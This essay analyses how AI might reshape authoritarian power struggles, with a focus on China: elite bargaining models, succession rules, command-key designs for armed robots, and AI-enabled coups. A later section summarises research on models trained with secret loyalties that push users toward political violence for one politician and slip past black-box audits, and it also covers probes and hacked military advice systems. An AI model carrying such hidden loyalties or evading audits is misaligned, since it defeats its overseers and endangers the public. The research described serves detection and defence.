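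Even a ruler who can get away with paying the elites nothing has to limit how often he punishes loyal ones by mistake, the false alarms that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe. Suppose he wrongly punishes a fraction f of loyal elites in each period, and each loses 4 points. Loyalty without pay is then worth −4f. Rebelling is worth −0.5, so the elites will rebel once f exceeds one in eight, even though they will probably lose. China's full generals have recently faced much worse odds of punishment than that, and none is known to have rebelled, but unlike the elites in the example, they could not safely decide as a group.

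### Why elites might strike before the machines arrive

A ruler who will soon owe his colleagues nothing must keep them from rebelling until then. The example can be extended to two periods with the same stakes in each. Elites who rebel at the start gain 10 points in each period if they win and lose 4 in each if they fail. With even odds, rebelling now is worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 8 = 6 points.

Without AI, the ruler can match the 6 that elites would gain by rebelling if he pays them 3 now and 3 in the second period. If he will have AI by the second period, the elites know he will pay nothing then, so he has to pay all 6 now. If he can't afford that, they do better to rebel before the AI arrives. Idi Amin seems to have reasoned similarly before he overthrew Obote in Uganda.

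The ruler could promise to keep giving the elites 3 points after he has the AI. But they have no reason to believe him, since he would then lose nothing by breaking the promise. To make it credible, he would have to leave them a way to remove him. For example, he could give the Politburo a key that his armed systems need to work, but that would restore the threat he built the systems to escape. He could also pay the elites in advance with something he can't easily take back, such as money held abroad. But in China, he could use that money as evidence in a corruption case against anyone who accepted it.

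The Chinese army's newspaper has made officers a promise of this kind, that AI will not replace commanders. Lim doubts that the newspaper can still keep it, and the officers have no way to enforce it.

Secrecy reduces how much a ruler must give the elites to keep them loyal. If they see only a 10 percent chance that the AI will arrive, they expect 2.7 points later and will accept 3.3 now. A ruler who can spare 5 points is safe as long as they put the chance below two-thirds. But secrecy can also hurt a ruler who isn't building AI. His colleagues cannot inspect the computers in his compound, so he has no way to reassure them and may have to give them more anyway.

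The value of rebelling also depends on who would control the AI after a successful revolt. If the leader of the revolt took it over and discarded his followers, they would enjoy the prize for only one period, and rebelling would be worth only 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 point to them. Davidson and colleagues warn that someone who seized power with human help could later replace even his closest allies with loyal AI systems. Plotters would find followers more easily if they could show that they would shut the system down or put it under joint control.

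| What the elites believe | Value of rebelling now | What they expect later if loyal | What the ruler must pay now |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI is coming | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| AI is certain to arrive | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| AI is certain to arrive, and a new ruler would use it against them too | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Gradual deployment lets the ruler spread his concessions to the elites over time. With three periods instead of two, rebelling at the start is worth 9 points. If the elites' chance of success drops from 50 to 25 percent after the first period, the ruler has to give them all 9 at once. If it drops first to 37.5 percent and then to 25, rebelling in the second period is still worth 2.5 points. The elites know he will have to give them that much then, so they will accept 6.5 in the first period. A ruler who can spare 7 points survives the gradual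 change but not the sudden one.

Small steps are also easier to explain. A ruler can present new cameras as protection against terrorists and armed robots as preparation for a war, and his colleagues may let each purchase pass, just as elites let small grabs for power pass in Svolik's model. But a slow rollout gives them time to resist. Counties in Hunan switched off the Zero Trust monitoring system while it was still a trial, though they had far less to fear from the centre than a Politburo member would have from an automated guard.

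### Could machines replace the elite?

In 2016 Heather Roff, who studies autonomous weapons, applied selectorate theory to them in a post on the Duck of Minerva blog. She argued that leaders have always had to satisfy the people who carry out violence for them. Autonomous weapons linked to tracking systems would do this work without demands for more money or objections to policy, and a leader could use them to frighten his own coalition into supporting him. Roff accepted that leaders need large bureaucracies and that people might eventually rise up, but she thought past experience was a limited guide because no ruler had ever had a system of repression that did not depend on people.

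*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. It argues that states and economies serve human interests partly because they need human labour and thought. Because of that need, people have some influence even over abhorrent systems, and those systems eventually collapse if they fail to support basic human needs. A security service that needs human officers has the same limit, because officers can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think competition could gradually remove people from such roles without anyone plotting to seize power.

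Davidson and colleagues focus more on leaders who deliberately replace officials with AI. They use the term *singular loyalty* for AI systems that openly obey one person or a small group above law and institutions. They write mainly about democracies, but note that an autocrat could also consolidate his power by replacing officials with loyal AI. A ruler who did this might be able to stay in power indefinitely.

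Some governments have already announced plans to replace officials with AI. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, reports that Russia's digital development minister told a forum in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its anchors are not real people, need no salary and will never be arrested.

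These statements are better evidence of what officials want, or want to be seen wanting, than of what they have achieved. A news anchor is also much easier to replace with AI than a garrison commander. In the invented Politburo of nine, the propaganda chief and the head of the leader's private office would probably lose importance first, because much of their work is handling text. The general and the security minister would stay important for longer. Partial automation could therefore leave the leader with fewer colleagues to satisfy, most of whom command armed men.

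### Seeing is not arresting

Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that AI helps autocrats see threats but leaves them dependent on people to act. A computer may identify a disloyal general, but officers still have to arrest him, and they can shirk, defect or disobey. Lian also expects autocrats' costs to rise. One likely reason is that better surveillance finds more suspects, which makes more work for enforcers whose loyalty the ruler has to buy.

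The Moscow coup of August 1991 supports Lian's argument. Better surveillance would not have helped Kryuchkov, because he already knew where Yeltsin was and Alpha's officers refused to storm the parliament.

A ruler could respond by watching the enforcers too. Nagawa, in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (2026), warns that autocrats with AI surveillance will root out the bureaucrats who stall orders, leak documents and refuse to cooperate. Surveillance should work well against one officer who quietly delays an arrest, but less well against a whole unit that refuses openly, because the ruler would already know who had disobeyed and would need another unit to punish them.

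Remotely controlled robots could reduce the number of enforcers a ruler needs. A reader commenting on Roff's post suggested that riot-control robots could need fewer operators than there are ordinary police, and that superiors could supervise those operators more closely through digital records. The operators could work unarmed in a few buildings, where a handful of armed loyalists could manage many of them. The ruler would still need those loyalists, but far fewer people could refuse his orders.

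Lian's argument is strongest when a regime has to control crowds, and weaker in a struggle among a few leaders in the same compound. Hua Guofeng's group needed only a few teams of guards to arrest the Gang of Four, and armed robots might be able to replace such guards. Enforcers who might refuse orders protect both the elites and the public, but the elites could therefore lose that protection well before the public does. They would keep some of it as long as people commanded the troops outside the compound, because those commanders might fight for an arrested patron, as commanders did in Aden.

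### The people who keep the systems running

A ruler who replaces unreliable ministers and guards with AI still needs people to build, maintain and retrain it. Gunitsky and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who came to decide who was emperor. The ruler would depend on fewer people than before, but he would understand them less well because their work is too technical for him to check. They could help a challenger by letting alerts arrive a few hours late.

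Niu (2026) uses the term "chancellorization" for a process in which a ruler keeps formal authority while the power to govern passes to those who handle his information and decisions. This happens because he cannot check what reaches him, a problem called the *verification gap*. In China, the first Ming emperor abolished the office of chancellor in 1380 because he feared a rival. Later emperors could not handle all the paperwork alone, so much of the chancellor's influence passed to the secretaries who drafted their replies and the eunuchs who carried documents. AI could handle far more paperwork than any secretary, but the gap would remain unless the ruler had an independent way to test its answers.

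The engineers' skills also give them less reason to be loyal. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) models subordinates who each choose how loyal to be, which affects the dictator's chance of survival. A competent subordinate has better prospects if the dictator falls, because the next ruler will want him too. This applies more to a good AI engineer than to a party secretary whose whole career depends on one patron. The ruler would then face the loyalty-competence trade-off again with the people who maintain his AI systems, because the systems will work less well if he hires less able engineers whom he trusts more.

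Russia's treatment of its technology workers shows how much a regime may offer to keep them. When IT specialists began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Gunitsky reports, the government deferred their conscription, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidized their mortgages. It exempted IT workers again when it mobilized reservists that September. These concessions are good evidence that the workers were hard to replace, but Russia also needed them for its economy and its war, so the concessions are only weak evidence of political power. Engineers have no troops and no standing in the party, so they are more likely to help someone else take power than to take it themselves.

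Many autocracies will have to rent their AI from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle, which are subject to American law, will run the UAE's largest AI data centre. In June 2026 a US export-control order barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. Gunitsky notes that rulers have long hired foreign guards, such as the Byzantine emperors' Varangian Guard. Such guards have few local allies and little claim to the throne, but their own government can call them home. Laos or Cuba would probably rent from China, which could then influence their leadership struggles by cutting off the service.

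Private Chinese companies such as DeepSeek build the country's leading models. The party can arrest their executives and take the companies over, which gives it more control over them than the UAE has over OpenAI. The party would still need engineers who understood the systems well enough to keep them working.

The engineers keep this leverage only as long as AI can't do their work too. Gunitsky expects rulers to need them for the foreseeable future, but he spoke to a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that the systems would soon run themselves. If the researcher is right, engineers who build such a system for a ruler are in the same position as the elites in the two-period example. They can demand the most just before they finish it, and they have no reason to believe the ruler's promises about what they will get afterwards.

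## Who would control AI security forces when the leader dies or falls ill?

AI could free a ruler from many of the people he depends on, but he will still die, and he may be ill for a long time first. Armed machines that obeyed him would then need a new commander. That person would have such an advantage over the rest of the leadership that the rules for passing on command could matter more than any vote on the successor.

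### Why rulers avoid naming an heir

In 1952 the political scientist John Herz described the *crown-prince problem*. An heir has a reason to overthrow the ruler, because he would take power sooner and might lose his place if he waits. He also has the means, because officials who expect him to rule begin to court him. But a ruler without an heir is in danger too. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) explains that such a ruler's supporters can't count on any reward for their loyalty after his death. They start preparing to fight over the succession, and some may stage a coup to get ahead of it.

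The economist Gordon Tullock suggested in 1987 that hereditary succession eases both problems. Everybody knows that the eldest son will inherit, and he is usually young enough to wait. According to a formal model in *The Prince--or Better No Prince?*, an heir can even protect the ruler, because any other challenger has to overcome both of them.

Sharman (2023), in *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies*, argues that naming an heir can leave his rivals with a coup as their only way to the top. Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe fell in 2017 after he made it clear that he wanted his wife to succeed him. Mexico's ruling party avoided this problem. Each president picked his successor from the cabinet but made it look as if three or four ministers were in the running until the last possible moment, so the losers had little time to react. Sharman counts 11 peaceful transfers of power under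 this system between 1934 and 2000. But Mexican presidents left office on a known date, and a leader who means to die in office can't time his announcement so well.

*Last step to the throne* presents another model, which predicts that ruler and heir are most likely to clash in the middle of their relationship. By then the heir has grown strong, but the ruler still expects to live long enough to make replacing the heir worthwhile. Lin Biao's fall fits this fairly well, since it came five years after Mao chose him and five years before Mao died.

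Most autocrats avoid the risk of naming a successor. *The Strategic Logic of Authoritarian Leadership Succession* (Lee, 2026), an undergraduate thesis with its own dataset, finds that authoritarian regimes had a formal successor in place only about 21 percent of the time between 1966 and 2023.

### What usually happens when a dictator dies

*When Dictators Die*, by Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, examines all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87 percent of cases the regime was still in power the next year, and in 76 percent it was still there five years later. When leaders left office in other ways, such as through coups, revolts or term limits, the figures were 43 and 32 percent. The pair's summary of the study for Good Authority, *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, explains that a dictator who dies in office leaves behind people who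 chose to support him and have privileges to protect.

The comparison makes natural deaths look more stabilizing than they are. The other group includes coups and revolts, which often aim to bring down the whole regime. Dictators who die in office have also ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for the rest, so their regimes were probably sturdier to begin with.

The study also measures only whether regimes survive, so it doesn't show how dangerous a leader's death can be for top officials even when the party stays in power. Soviet rule outlived Stalin, but his colleagues arrested Beria and had him shot within ten months of Stalin's death. The Chinese party stayed in power after Mao died, while his widow went to prison. Coups followed only 6 percent of the deaths, or about five, but a count of coups would miss both arrests.

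Highly personalized dictatorships, which lacked a strong party or military, collapsed after 22 percent of leaders' deaths, compared with 6 percent for institutionalized ones. Formal succession rules may also help. In *Winning the Game of Thrones*, Meng (2021) finds that African autocracies whose constitutions named the vice-president as successor were more likely to have peaceful transitions. She argues that the vice-president needs real resources, because an heir without a power base will not deter rivals. In an earlier version, presented in 2017 at NES, a Moscow economics school, she reported that having a ruling party did not strongly predict a peaceful succession.

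Sharman doubts that succession rules cause the stability attributed to them. He estimated the risk of a coup for 2,400 country-years in 103 countries and found that autocracies were less likely to have a vice-president when the risk was high. Perhaps only rulers who are already secure can risk having an heir. That objection applies more to research on coups against living rulers, such as *Countering Coups*, than to Meng's finding about what happens when rulers leave. Even then, others may try to break the succession rules. When Malawi's president died in 2012, his allies plotted to keep the vice-president, Joyce Banda, from succeeding him, but she took office as the constitution required, according to *Constitutional provisions and executive succession*.

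### From kings to general secretaries

The best evidence for Tullock's idea comes from Kokkonen and Sundell, who studied 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as overthrown if domestic enemies murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

| Succession rule | Monarchs | Overthrown | Average reign | Average age gap to successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
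| Eldest son inherits | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Election by the elite | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Next brother inherits | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

States that let the eldest son inherit may have had stronger kings anyway, so Kokkonen and Sundell also compared different periods within the same state. The yearly risk of overthrow was still about 66 percent lower when the eldest son was next in line than when kings were elected. Brothers were the most dangerous heirs, which suggests that a ruler is safer with no heir than with one about his own age.

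Only part of this applies to a ruling party. The point about age should still hold, because a 50-year-old heir to a 75-year-old general secretary has time to wait. But a party leader can drop his heir at any time, as Mao did, whereas a prince's father could not easily cancel a claim that came from birth. Even a young party heir therefore has a reason to hurry. Other people in the party also have a claim to the top job, and no law of inheritance requires them to give it up.

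A communist party can adopt hereditary succession, as North Korea's did. Kokkonen and Sundell cite research by Jason Brownlee, who found that elites accept a ruler's son mainly when the ruler came before the party and there is no tested way of choosing leaders. Kim Il Sung built his party around himself, whereas China's party was 31 years old when Xi was born.

### China before the 2027 congress

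In March 2018 China's legislature abolished the president's limit of two consecutive terms. The posts of general secretary and CMC chairman had no such limit, so the change mattered mainly as a sign that Xi would not leave on his predecessors' timetable.

The next party congress is due in autumn 2027, when Xi will be 74. The party has started to select delegates, and a fourth term would extend his rule to 20 years, according to *내 후계자는 없다” 시진핑, 20년 장기집권 길 열리나…내년 당대회 4연임 주목* (이, 2026). A researcher in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) says that personalist rulers who last that long mostly die in office, and that their regimes usually survive.

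Xi has no apparent heir. Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026) quotes the China specialist Xulio Ríos, who considers Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier on the Politburo Standing Committee, someone to watch but sees no conclusive sign that Xi has chosen him. Ding is 64, about nine years younger than Xi. That is close to the average age gap between European kings and their heirs under brother succession, the most dangerous of the three succession rules for the king. But Ding rose as Xi's aide and has no known following in the army, so he would probably threaten Xi less than the comparison implies.

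Manoj Kewalramani, in RSIS's *What Zhang Youxia’s Purge Could Mean for China’s 21st Party Congress* (2026), considers a fourth term for Xi plausible, but writes that Xi could instead name an heir who would take over in 2032, or give up the general secretary's post and keep the military chairmanship. Kewalramani suspects that Xi purged Zhang Youxia partly to prepare for the succession, because a general of Zhang's standing could have influenced the choice of heir or dominated the heir later.

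The purge could plausibly have this effect, but there is little evidence that it was Xi's motive. The purge could also backfire. In 1976 Hua Guofeng needed Marshal Ye Jianying to vouch for him with the commanders. Xi's heir would have fewer generals to fear but might have nobody to vouch for him.

If Xi died in office, the vice-president would become president under the state constitution. China therefore has the kind of rule that Meng recommends, but only for the least powerful of Xi's three main posts. The party constitution names no successor to the general secretary or the CMC chairman, so the Central Committee would have to fill both vacancies. Neither constitution sets out a way to declare a leader unfit.

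### Whose orders would the machines accept?

No government has publicly deployed AI forces that could guard or arrest leaders without human soldiers, so any account of how such forces would behave in a succession is based on analysis rather than past cases.

Suppose a Politburo has armed robots around its compound and in the capital. They obey only orders with a valid digital signature, a code that nobody can produce without a secret key. The designers could require a signature from the current general secretary personally, from whoever holds his office, or from any five members of a seven-person committee that includes him.

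| Event | Bound to the person | Bound to the office | Bound to five of seven keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden death | Robots stop or follow old orders; aides who can hide the death gain | A deputy gains, or whoever records the new office-holder | Any five of the six survivors can command |
| Disputed illness | Aides at the bedside gain | Whoever certifies the illness gains | Five colleagues can act without a diagnosis |
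| Rival claimant | Robots obey the old leader, even after a lawful dismissal | The claimant who gets into the records first gains | Robots stop unless one side has five keys |
| Leader held by his aides | Captors gain if they can force or fake his approval | Captors can also gain by extracting a resignation | Captors need at least four more keys |

Robots that obey only the leader protect him very well while he is healthy and free, because even a rival who won over the whole Politburo could not command them. When he dies, nobody can give them a valid order. If they shut down, human troops decide the outcome, but if they keep following his last instructions, they might lock the premier out of the building where his colleagues are choosing a successor.

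Aides who learned first that the leader had died could hide his death and keep issuing orders if they had his key or could imitate his face and voice. The designers could require him to confirm every day that he was alive, but he would then lose his forces if he spent two days unconscious after surgery. A longer interval would give impostors more time. After a stroke, he might still pass a fingerprint check while somebody else decided what he signed. In 1976, Mao's colleagues had to rely on his nephew to tell them what he wanted.

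The leader could register an heir whose key would start working when the leader died. This would bring back the crown-prince problem in a worse form, because killing the leader would give the heir control of an army. The leader could keep the name secret, as the Yongzheng emperor did in the 18th century by sealing his heir's name in a box in the palace. Others would then not know whom to court, and the heir would not know that he stood to gain from the leader's death. But an heir chosen in secret might lack the power base that Meng considers necessary. Colleagues who feared the leader's choice would also have a reason to act while he was weak but still alive.

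If the robots obey whoever holds a particular office, the leader's death would not leave them without a commander for long, because a successor would take over the office. But the robots need a record of who holds it, and whoever keeps that record becomes very powerful. When human officers wait to see which side is winning, a wronged claimant has some time to rally support. Robots would immediately obey the claimant named in the record, who might arrest his rival before the Central Committee met.

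Illness would be the easiest route to a palace coup. In Tunisia in 1987, Prime Minister Zine El Abidine Ben Ali had a group of doctors declare President Habib Bourguiba unfit, then replaced him under the constitution. In 1991, the men who isolated Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he was ill and that his vice-president had taken over. Robots programmed to obey whoever was president would have obeyed the vice-president if the plotters had been able to change the record of who held that office.

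China would also have to decide which office would command the robots. If it chose the military chairmanship, and Xi kept only that post, as in one of Kewalramani's scenarios, the robots would guard a general secretary who could not command them.

**A committee** could control the robots jointly. If it had seven keyholders and five had to approve each order, any three could block one. After one keyholder died, any two could. If two rivals for the succession were both keyholders and each had one ally on the committee, either rival and his ally could stop the robots. That would help whichever side had more human troops nearby.

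The designers could avoid such a deadlock by requiring only a majority of the keyholders who can be reached. Plotters would then have a reason to make some keyholders unreachable. If they arrested three of the seven, they would need three keys instead of five. Hua's group did much the same in October 1976, when it arrested its opponents before the Politburo voted.

Joint approval best protects a leader who has been taken captive, but it is also the most dangerous design for a healthy leader, because five colleagues could turn the robots on him. Xi has spent years removing majority decisions from military command and would be very unlikely to accept it. He might agree to a mixed design in which the robots obeyed only him, but control passed to the committee if they didn't hear from him for three days. His colleagues could then take control by cutting him off from the robots for three days,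 about as long as Gorbachev's captors held him.

### Could a dead ruler stay in command?

Some researchers think AI could do away with succession. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues note that totalitarian regimes have fallen at vulnerable moments such as a dictator's death, and argue that AI systems could provide continuity because they are hard to kill. But about seven in eight of the regimes that Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied survived the year after a leader's death without AI. AI might make more difference to whether the leader's policies and chosen heir survive. Stalin's successors, for example, began to undo his policies within weeks of his death.

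*AGI and Lock-In* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues in more detail that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all the work that people do, could preserve a detailed record of someone's values and pursue them for a very long time. Copies in different places could check one another for errors. A system with that record could work out what the ruler would have wanted in situations he had not foreseen.

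The main objection is that living people would still have to maintain and interpret the system. In October 1976, both the Gang of Four and their opponents claimed to speak for Mao, who had criticized the Gang but saw no urgency in acting against them. A model trained on everything he had said might have given answers that favored either side, depending on how someone worded the question and which remarks it weighted most heavily.

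Finnveden and colleagues answer that sufficiently advanced AI could do the maintenance and the interpreting too. If it could also run the power stations, repair the robots and guard the computers, the objection would be much weaker. Until then, living people could retrain the system or switch it off. If Stalin had left behind a machine that kept ordering arrests, Beria, Malenkov and Khrushchev would all have had good reason to disable it before they turned on each other. A weaker successor might keep such a machine running as long as its answers suited him, because people might obey an order in the dead leader's name more readily than one in his own.

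## Could a faction capture the AI systems that security forces depend on?

A faction could take control of armed machines, or of the software that police and commanders rely on, while the leader is alive and in office as well as when he dies. In their April 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups, Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors that advanced AI would introduce. AI systems could openly obey one person or a small group (*singular loyalty*). They could have a hidden disposition to serve someone other than their apparent master (*secret loyalty*). Or a few people could have *exclusive access* to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

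Davidson and colleagues write that the danger exists in both autocracies and democracies. Their remedies are specific to democracies, although they think many of the principles apply more broadly. Several depend on courts, legislatures or auditors that can defy the head of state, and China has none.

### The insiders

China's chairman responsibility system gives the chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC) final authority over the armed forces, so engineers who built robots that obeyed only him would be following the rules. In a democracy, a president who wanted such robots would have to overcome laws and public resistance. A faction's best chance of capturing such machines in China would be to control the orders that reach them in the chairman's name. The people closest to those orders work in the leader's own office, the CMC's General Office and the Information Support Force, which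 has run the army's networks since 2024.

Someone would have to insert a secret loyalty while training or adapting a system. People at the firms that build the models would be well placed to do this, as would technical staff in the security ministries and the army who adapt the models for their own use. Davidson and colleagues worry most about company executives, who could have AI systems do the work with no human witnesses and pass the loyalty on to each new generation of models.

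A Chinese AI executive would be an unlikely candidate for general secretary. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) examined 52 leading figures in the country's AI industry and found that only seven belonged to the Communist Party, most of them officials or laboratory directors. A founder who secretly makes an AI system loyal to one person is more likely to do so for a patron in the Politburo, or because a security minister has threatened him, than to take power himself.

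A faction could gain exclusive access to advanced AI without plotting to. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the most advanced systems exist first inside the companies that develop them, where a few people have privileged access. In May 2026 Chinese legal experts discussed barring the most sensitive models from public release or restricting them to domestic use, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). If Beijing did this, somebody would have to decide which officials could use them. A security minister with the best system for finding software flaws would have a large advantage in a power struggle with a premier who had only a public chatbot.

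### How the party supervises AI companies

China's regulators pay close attention to what models tell the public. They require companies to file any generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed national filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records another 48 in January and February, and a later notice from the same organization records another 72.

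Providers must register their algorithm with the central internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and their service with its provincial counterpart (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). Regulators enforce these rules. Officials in the city of Wuxi, for example, summoned a firm that had neither registered its application nor run the required safety evaluations (MLex, *AI company in China's Jiangsu summoned over registration breach as oversight tightens*, 2026). The government also tries to dictate what goes into models and then tests what comes out (Woo, *China is worried AI threatens party rule*, 2025).

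In 2026 the Chinese government also tightened its control over the AI industry's technology and people. In April the state planning agency ordered the US company Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. The Commerce Ministry then discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to treat leaks of AI technology as national security offences and whether to restrict who may fund start-ups. In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

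ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that, under rules that took effect on September 15, the Chinese government can stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export rules in a way that endangers security. Leading AI specialists at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have faced travel restrictions since early 2026. According to a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, the spouses and children of some executives now need permission to go abroad too.

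These controls make it harder for a foreign government to recruit a Chinese engineer, but easier for a Chinese official to coerce one. An engineer whose family needs Beijing's approval to travel will find it hard to refuse a favour to the official who grants it.

The state owns little of some of the companies it controls this way. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, holds 81.6 percent of its Chinese operating company. He also led its June funding round himself, Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. A national AI fund owns 0.28 percent but holds the only outside shares with voting rights, according to WireScreen. At Moonshot, another leading developer, WireScreen traced 18.1 percent of the Chinese company to 18 government bodies, none of which is listed as a direct shareholder. But shareholdings are a poor guide to power here,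 because the party can detain a founder however many shares he owns.

None of these measures is designed to find a model that favours one Chinese leader over another. The filing rules target services that could sway the public, so they probably don't cover a model that a ministry adapts for its own investigators. In October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration and the state planning agency issued guidelines on how government bodies should deploy large models. But the Cyberspace Administration works for a party commission that Xi chairs, so it could plausibly check models for disloyalty to Xi but could hardly tell the rest of the Politburo that a model was too loyal to him.

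### Can auditors find a hidden loyalty?

Researchers have only recently begun to test this. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes the first test models with a narrow secret loyalty, built from three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen model. Each model encouraged users to commit extreme acts, such as political violence, to help one particular politician, but only when the users held extreme views that would benefit him. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant. The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most 2.5 percent of similar conversations that were not.

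Lamerton and Roger then tried *black-box audits*, in which the auditor judges a model only by its answers. They used five techniques and varied how much the auditor knew.

| What the auditor knew | Highest share of answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The same, plus what triggers this one | 0% |
| The same as in the first row, plus which politician it serves | 17% |

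A Politburo's auditor would have a better chance than the last row suggests, because there would be only a few dozen plausible beneficiaries to check, and the auditor could ask about each of them hundreds of times. But Lamerton and Roger also trained models in which the disloyal examples made up only 3 to 12.5 percent of the training data. With these models, even an auditor who knew the politician's name got at most one revealing answer in 30 attempts.

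Audits can also implicate the wrong person. When Lamerton and Roger gave auditors full knowledge of one model's loyalty, 18 percent of its answers favoured the politician it was trained to serve. When they substituted the names of other politicians, 4 to 8 percent of the answers seemed loyal to them. A careful researcher can tell these results apart, but a discipline inspector who wanted to destroy a minister could report the 8 percent and leave out the comparison.

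Checking the training data worked better. A second AI model read random samples and picked out disloyal examples even when they were rare, though it made more mistakes as they became rarer. But in a party-state, the company or ministry under suspicion would hold the data and could hand over a copy with those examples removed.

Other auditors look inside the model. A *probe* is a small program that reads a model's internal activity for signs of deception. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports probes that detect sabotage, as well as deception that the model never puts into words. They were highly effective in a test with hidden goals where earlier probes had failed. But *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that how easily a planted behaviour can be detected depends strongly on how researchers trained the model. A method that catches test models might therefore miss one whose maker was trying to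 defeat it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether tools tested on planted behaviours also work on natural ones. That uncertainty matters less for secret loyalties, because they are planted.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that secret loyalties are easier to study than general misbehaviour because they favour a specific person or group. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* leaves open whether developers can remove a loyalty once they have found it.

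The test models are also much simpler than the agents that would matter most in a coup. Banerjee and Aarne judge in *AI Integrity* (2026) that current models lack the awareness and independence to scheme for a hidden master across many situations, though they think this could change soon. Davidson and colleagues conceded in 2025 that secretly planting a loyalty in a prominent model would be very difficult, because the training took a lot of technical work and the resulting deception was easy to discover. They expect this to become much easier as models grow more capable and AI takes over the work of AI researchers.

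### What plotters would still need people for

The plotters of 1953, 1964, 1976 and 1991 needed some people to carry out arrests, guard prisoners and cut telephone lines, and others to agree, vote or stay out of the way. The third column of the table is based on hypothetical machines far more capable than any known to guard a leader today.

| Seizure | What people had to do | What automation could take over | What it could not |
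|---|---|---|---|
| 1953, against Beria | Seize him, replace his guards, bring tanks into Moscow | All three | Trust among Khrushchev, Malenkov and Bulganin; acceptance by the party |
| 1964, against Khrushchev | Change his guards, control telephones, keep the army out, vote | Everything except the votes | Majorities in the Presidium and Central Committee |
| 1976, against the Gang of Four | Make the arrests, occupy the broadcasters, win over commanders and Shanghai | The arrests and the occupation | Hua's alliance with Ye; Shanghai's decision to give in |
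| 1991, against Gorbachev | Isolate him, storm the Russian parliament | Both | Kryuchkov's and Yazov's willingness to order the assault; Yeltsin's public support |

Automation would have mattered most in 1991, when the assault troops refused to attack, and least in 1964, when the plotters' main task was to persuade colleagues who could have betrayed them.

The army's role in 1964 is harder to classify. The defence minister had to agree to do nothing, and a machine could be designed to do nothing too. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview, Davidson suggests that a plot might succeed if 10 percent of the AI systems were secretly loyal to it and the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Engineers might well program armed robots to stop when they receive contradictory orders, because stopping seems safest. In a coup, that rule would help whichever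 side had a few machines that kept operating.

AI could also help plotters win over the people they still need. Davidson and colleagues imagine officers hacking an advice system that most of the military uses, then using it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support. Plotters used to need a radio station or a meeting of generals to create that belief, and someone at the meeting might object. An officer who consulted the system alone would not see whether his colleagues believed it.

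### Three forces and one model

Suppose a ruler divides the defence of his capital among a guard regiment, the armed police and an army garrison, and a plot succeeds only if it wins over all three. If the plotters have an independent 30% chance of winning over each force, their chance of success is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. Now suppose all three forces depend on one AI model, so that whoever captures it controls them all, even though each force still has its own commander. If the plotters have a 30% chance of capturing the model, their chance of success is also 30%, about eleven times higher than before.

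| Assumption | Chance that the plot succeeds |
|---|---|
| Three independent forces | 0.027 |
| Two of the three depend on one model | 0.09 |
| All three depend on one model | 0.3 |
| All three depend on one model, which is harder to capture (0.1) | 0.1 |
| Human forces that follow one another (0.3, then 0.6, then 0.8) | 0.144 |

The fourth row shows that a ruler can't easily solve the problem by guarding the shared model better. He would have to cut the chance of capture below 2.7 percent to be as safe as he was with three independent forces.

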